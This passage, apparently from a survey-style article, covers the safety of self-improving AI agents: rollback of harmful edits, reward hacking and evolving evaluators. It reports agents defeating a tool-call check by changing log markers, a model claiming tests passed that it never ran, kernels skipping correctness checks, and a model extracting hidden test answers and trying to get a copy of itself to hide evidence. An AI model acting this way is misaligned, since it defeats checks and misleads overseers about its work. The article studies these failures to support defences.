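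Edits to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the agent asked, though it should have removed them by default. The modified agents also completed 47.2% of the tasks, against 35.7% for the copies, so a gate based only on task completion would have approved the edits overall.

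Das and colleagues then built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks a response if the reasoning contains an unresolved risk. In a test with the model Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harmful responses for edits to instructions and memory, but only 54.8% for edits to tools. An agent can reason sensibly and still call a faulty tool, because the fault is inside the tool. Kimi K2.5 also judged what was safe throughout the study, so some of the labels may be wrong.

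The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists further benchmarks of this kind. One of them, SkillMisevo-Bench, tests whether a skill an agent wrote in one session has harmful effects in a new one.

### Going back to an earlier version

Once someone has found a harmful edit, the obvious remedy is to roll it back. This requires a saved copy of every version the system has used, with a record of each version's parent, its changes and the tests it passed. An archive like the DGM's already holds most of this.

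A self-modifying agent also needs a recovery routine that it cannot edit, because a bad edit may leave it unable to undo its own changes. A small separate program can restore the previous version if the new one fails to start or stops responding. The saved copies must also be stored where the agent cannot change them, or an edit that cleans up old files could delete them.

Ren and colleagues, in their survey of self-improving agents, describe harness edits as "more easily reversible" than changes to a model's weights. Weight changes are also easy to reverse if the system keeps a full copy of the old weights, but for a model with 27 billion weights, that copy takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing only the edit takes less space, and the system can reverse some edits by calculation. For example, if it multiplied a component's output by eleven, it can divide by eleven later.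 Clipping large weights can't be reversed this way because it sets weights of different sizes to the same limit, and their original values can't be worked out from the edited model.

#### Choosing what to run next

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can detect a failure, have a correct version in its archive and still keep running the faulty program.

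Researchers had language models edit programs that carry out protected actions, such as reading a private record. The original program asks the service for permission before every action. To make fewer requests, a model might change the program to store the answer and ask again only when the user's access token changes. This change passed every test. After several rounds of editing, the researchers changed the rules so that permission also depended on someone higher up, who could withdraw it without changing the token. The edited program then kept acting after permission had been withdrawn. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe in this way. The original program stayed correct because it asked before every action.

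The researchers then tested whether archives recover from such a change, using selection code from the DGM and from OpenEvolve, an evolutionary coding program. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it was still choosing an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 of 48 runs, even though all 22 archives contained a correct one. When the system retested its archive under the new rules, it chose a correct program every time. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 runs with retested scores still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 of the 48 with old scores.

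A gate can keep a faulty program running even when the scores are up to date. ELITE keeps the old parent whenever a merged child fails its checks, which is sensible if the parent works but leaves an unsafe program in use if the parent is unsafe. In one comparison, this happened in all 14 cases where the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14.

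The version the editor tried to repair also mattered. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues took 42 faulty programs and gave the editors six rounds to fix each one. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the faulty code, compared with one when they started again from the original program. Most of the gap came from one of the three models, Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

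These findings support what the researchers call validated rollback, in which the system returns to an earlier version only if that version passes the current tests, and pauses if none does. In 288 runs of 12 rounds each, this method always ended with a correct program, and the programs cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. Retesting before a rollback is essential because, of the 72 most recent versions that had passed all the old tests, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 made other mistakes.

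The conditions were favourable, since every run began with a correct program and the tests were accurate. Many real agents have no original version known to be correct. Where the first version was weak, as in the DGM, reverting to it would also discard most of what made the agent useful.

#### What rollback cannot repair

Later edits may depend on the faulty one. Suppose edit 12 made the search tool return structured records and also introduced the limit on file size, and edits 13 to 20 all use the records. Going back to version 11 would also undo the eight later edits. Removing only edit 12 would break the code that reads the records. The best repair is probably a new edit that removes the size limit and keeps the records, but that requires diagnosing the fault, which rollback was supposed to make unnecessary. Small, separate edits help because the size limit would then have been its own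 edit and could have been removed alone.

Somebody also has to notice the fault. If the search tool encounters a large file about once every five days and one affected user in ten complains, the first complaint arrives after about 50 days on average. By then, an agent that accepts two edits a week will have accepted about 14 more.

Restoring the old program does not reverse what the new one did. The money that the customer service agent refunded is gone, and a private record that an assistant sent to an employer cannot be unsent. In one set of Yunbei Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every program edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct at the start and end, but unauthorised actions occurred in between. When actions cannot be undone, a system needs protection while they are happening, such as a separate permission check that the agent cannot edit. The researchers tried such a check, and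 it prevented unauthorised actions even when the program behind it was faulty, though some guarded programs still failed to do work they were allowed to do.

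## What if an edit satisfies the test without improving the system?

Validated rollback worked in those experiments because the tests were accurate. If a test is flawed, an edit can pass it every time and still leave the system no better, or even worse.

The invented file-search agent could raise its score on the 50 practice tasks in several such ways. An edit might add a note to the agent's prompt that contracts are usually in a folder called Legal, which is true of the practice files but not of most users' files. This is *overfitting*, in which the agent gets better at the practice tasks but not at others. Another edit might make the agent look for a file where the test's designers left the correct answers. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An edit might also alter the scoring program so that an empty answer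 counts as correct. This changes the evaluator, so scores from before and after the edit can no longer be compared directly.

New tasks usually expose overfitting, but they may not expose reward hacking, because they could come with an answer file too. If the scoring program has changed, every task will show a gain.

### Why repetition makes it worse

Suppose an edit changes the score by x + y, where x is a real improvement and y is a change in the score alone. Unlike luck, y comes back on every retest. If x and y vary independently from edit to edit, each along a bell curve with an average of zero and standard deviations σx and σy, then the real share of a gain is on average

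σx² / (σx² + σy²)

With σx at 3 points and σy at 4, an edit that raises the score by 10 points has improved the system by 3.6. The next round builds on that edit and selects for the score again. As the obvious real improvements run out, σx falls. Once it reaches 1 point, with σy still at 4, a 10-point gain contains only about 0.6 points of real improvement.

A single serious flaw in the test can be enough to let such an edit through. If one edit in 200 exploits the flaw, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 edits will, and later edits are likely to build on it because of its high score. Statistical gates reject gains that could be luck, so they offer no protection against an edit that scores higher by exploiting the flaw.

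The abstract of *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports an experiment in which agents repeatedly edited programs to improve their scores on visible tests, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. The share of runs in which the visible score rose without a gain on the hidden tests grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure also counts overfitting, and the agents were editing other programs rather than themselves.

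### Documented cases

The best-known early case comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. EURISKO invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each one a worth score that rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. By Lenat's account, one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score. He could not see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It had altered the records that the scoring rule relied on, not the rule itself. Lenat responded by adding a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

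#### Invented tool calls in the DGM

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a side experiment with the DGM. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long context, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using any tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run them. The researchers wanted the DGM to find edits to stop this.

To detect invented tool calls, the harness added special markers to its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 on each of three tasks, depending first on whether it avoided such text and then on whether it used tools in every call to the model.

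One agent scored 1.67 without defeating the check. The edits that produced it included ways to remove invented tool calls from the model's output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. Its last edit replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the problem remained. Zhang and colleagues traced the perfect score to that edit.

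They had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that hacking was more frequent when they did not. But the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could defeat it by editing that code, without seeing or changing the check itself. The edit may not have been an attempt to cheat, since a comment in the new code describes it as a move to a structured format. Either way, a rule that selects agents by this score would favor the one that defeated the check over the one that reduced the problem.

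#### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer edits other programs rather than itself, but it uses a similar loop. It rewrites *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips, to make them faster. In February 2025, the company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The evaluation was supposed to measure each kernel's speed and check that its results were correct.

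Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and saw that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana AI then admitted in a statement that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had allowed it to skip the check in a number of cases.

The company later published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested its method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Some kernels had achieved false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

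Kernels could exploit many of these loopholes without attacking the evaluation code. KernelBench tested each task with only one input configuration, and on some tasks the output hardly changed between runs, so a kernel could pass without doing the full computation. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values. Their method produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark, a real gain but far below the original claim.

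#### False speed-ups in AIDE²

The company Weco AI looked for false speed-ups in its own system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which edits the harness of a research agent based on AIDE. While the agent works on a task, it sees a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data that the agent never sees. AIDE² keeps an edit only if the edited agent achieves the best average private grade so far.

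In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 edits and kept seven, including a new search method and ways of managing the agent's memory. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from the run on writing kernels, a type of task that had not been used in selection. The rate of reward hacking, meaning gains in measured performance that did not reflect the intended improvement, fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

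The private grade may explain the drop. An agent that inflates its public score with a trick gains nothing if the trick fails on the private data, so selection should favour agents that rely less on tricks. But the final rate is still nearly one in three, and the result comes from a single run by the system's own developers.

### When cheating decides the measurement

These cases involve older models or narrow tasks, but stronger models can also find flaws in better tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models that edited their own harnesses in Xu's experiment. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

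METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

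| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate varies by a factor of about 24 or more depending on how cheating is handled. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding those attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The wording of prompts and tasks may also affect how often a model cheats.

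The same behaviour could determine which versions are kept if a model like this one writes the edits or works inside the agent that a gate is testing, although METR wasn't testing self-modification. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

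### Defending the score

Putting the scoring out of the editor's reach, as Lenat did, is still the obvious place to start. The DGM case shows that the evidence the scoring program reads must be protected in the same way. If a separate program had recorded each tool call as it happened, removing the markers from the agent's log would not have hidden anything.

#### Hidden tests

Repeated selection can favor lucky agents even when the tests are private. AIDE² compared 100 agents on the same private data, so some of the rise in the private grade may be due to chance. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence of a real improvement. On two of them, however, an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final agent, despite having a lower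 private grade.

Hidden tests are also less useful if they share the visible tests' flaw. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files or writing code that recognised the test cases. Adding hidden tests improved the detection of cheating only slightly. A language model judge was much better at spotting clear cases.

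The test's answers also have to stay hidden from the system. The software company Cursor examined successful attempts by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor sells a coding product and ran this audit itself, though its own model's score fell more than Opus's. Self-editing agents that practise on such tasks could become better at finding answers rather than at programming.

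#### A second measure

A measure that isn't used to select changes can reveal when a change has improved only the score used for selection. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the score of one of the company's models on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. There was no similar jump on other benchmarks, so the staff suspected reward hacking. They found that the model was taking solutions from the project history left in the test environment. They removed the history, but when they read samples of the model's work, they found that this was not the only problem.

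A second measure works best when its flaws differ from those of the first. It also must not be used to select edits. If a system starts rejecting every edit that lowers the second measure, it will also be selecting for edits that exploit any flaws in that measure.

#### Reading the edits

People found the tricks in EURISKO, the DGM and the AI CUDA Engineer by looking at what the programs did, not just at their scores. A suspiciously good result is often the best place to look. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. The lab also describes models that call existing library functions instead of writing a kernel, which anyone can see by reading the code.

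Language models can do some of this reading. Lange and colleagues used three to screen kernels before running them, each checking for a different type of error. They were 73% to 82% accurate, which is useful for filtering out bad kernels but too low to catch every trick. Having agents criticise their own work is less dependable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that self-criticism reduced hacking on kernel tasks by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, had no consistent effect on algorithm problems and increased hacking in some settings.

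Removing every version that is caught cheating may leave versions that are simply better at avoiding detection. METR raises a related concern about future models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If later models show far fewer such problems, METR says it could become more worried, because training may have taught them to evade the monitoring.

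### Letting the improvement procedure change

Keeping everything outside the agent fixed also has a drawback, because the system can never correct a weakness in the fixed parts. In the DGM, for example, the step that turns failure logs into requests for edits never changes. Coding practice can make the DGM better at implementing those edits, since they are changes to code. But an agent that gets better at writing poems would not become better at editing its own program.

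In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the part that writes the edits editable too. Their system, a successor to the DGM, is the one to which Xie and colleagues added a forecaster. Its gains on the Polyglot coding benchmark were comparable to the DGM's. It did much better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and those gains carried over to held-out tasks.

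The editing procedure itself seems to have improved. For example, it acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. When the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics, the part that writes edits accounted for nearly all the benefit. This is better evidence of improved self-editing than a higher score on the original tasks would be.

The system could not edit its own tests. The tasks, evaluation method and underlying language models stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The results support letting the system change its editing procedure, but provide little evidence about what would happen if it could also change how it was scored.

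### Letting the evaluator change

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) goes further by replacing some of its evaluators during a run. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that a fixed evaluator can be too weak, become too easy to satisfy or leave openings for reward hacking. Work such as writing papers may also have no benchmark.

The RQGM divides its search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one fixed evaluator grades the agents' work while the system develops possible replacements and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the system installs the evaluator that does best on these examples. It then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares grades from two standards. The examples and the scoring program stay fixed.

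The known answers limit how far an evaluator can drift. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on them. If every measured accuracy is within η of the true value, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the measurement error is at most 2 points, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. This limit applies only to the known examples, and the replacement could still be worse at judging the new kinds of work that the agents produce.

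On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, agents took practical tests and received grades from a code reviewer that evolved alongside them. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. These percentages fit a test of 28 tasks, or a multiple of 28, so the lead could be as small as two tasks. On Polyglot, the RQGM scored 71.7% and the fixed-evaluator search scored 69.9%.

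#### Fixing a biased reviewer

The experiment on scientific papers provides the strongest argument for changing the evaluator. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writing agent could exploit this bias to get papers accepted without making them better. The RQGM therefore collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones.

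However, the original reviewers had accepted half of the human papers in the dataset, so the new reviewer achieved equal treatment partly by being stricter with everyone. It matched the known decisions 80% of the time, less often than the biased reviewer did. Rewarding it for rejecting AI-written papers also assumes that the earlier acceptances were mistakes, though some may have been deserved.

#### Checking agents with outside graders

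Iacob and colleagues compared the writing agents using a panel of four AI reviewers, one of which came from the RQGM. The panel accepted 40.5% of papers by the best RQGM writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. Without the RQGM's own reviewer, the average acceptance rates were 43.7% and 25.7%, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer. But the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the RQGM writer's papers, and no human reviewers saw them.

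The result for mathematical proofs was less convincing. A panel of three AI graders gave the best RQGM agent an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems. Without the RQGM's own grader, the RQGM agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The RQGM agent produced more proofs that earned at least 6 points, but only 48.3% of its proofs received full marks, compared with 55.0% for the human-designed system.
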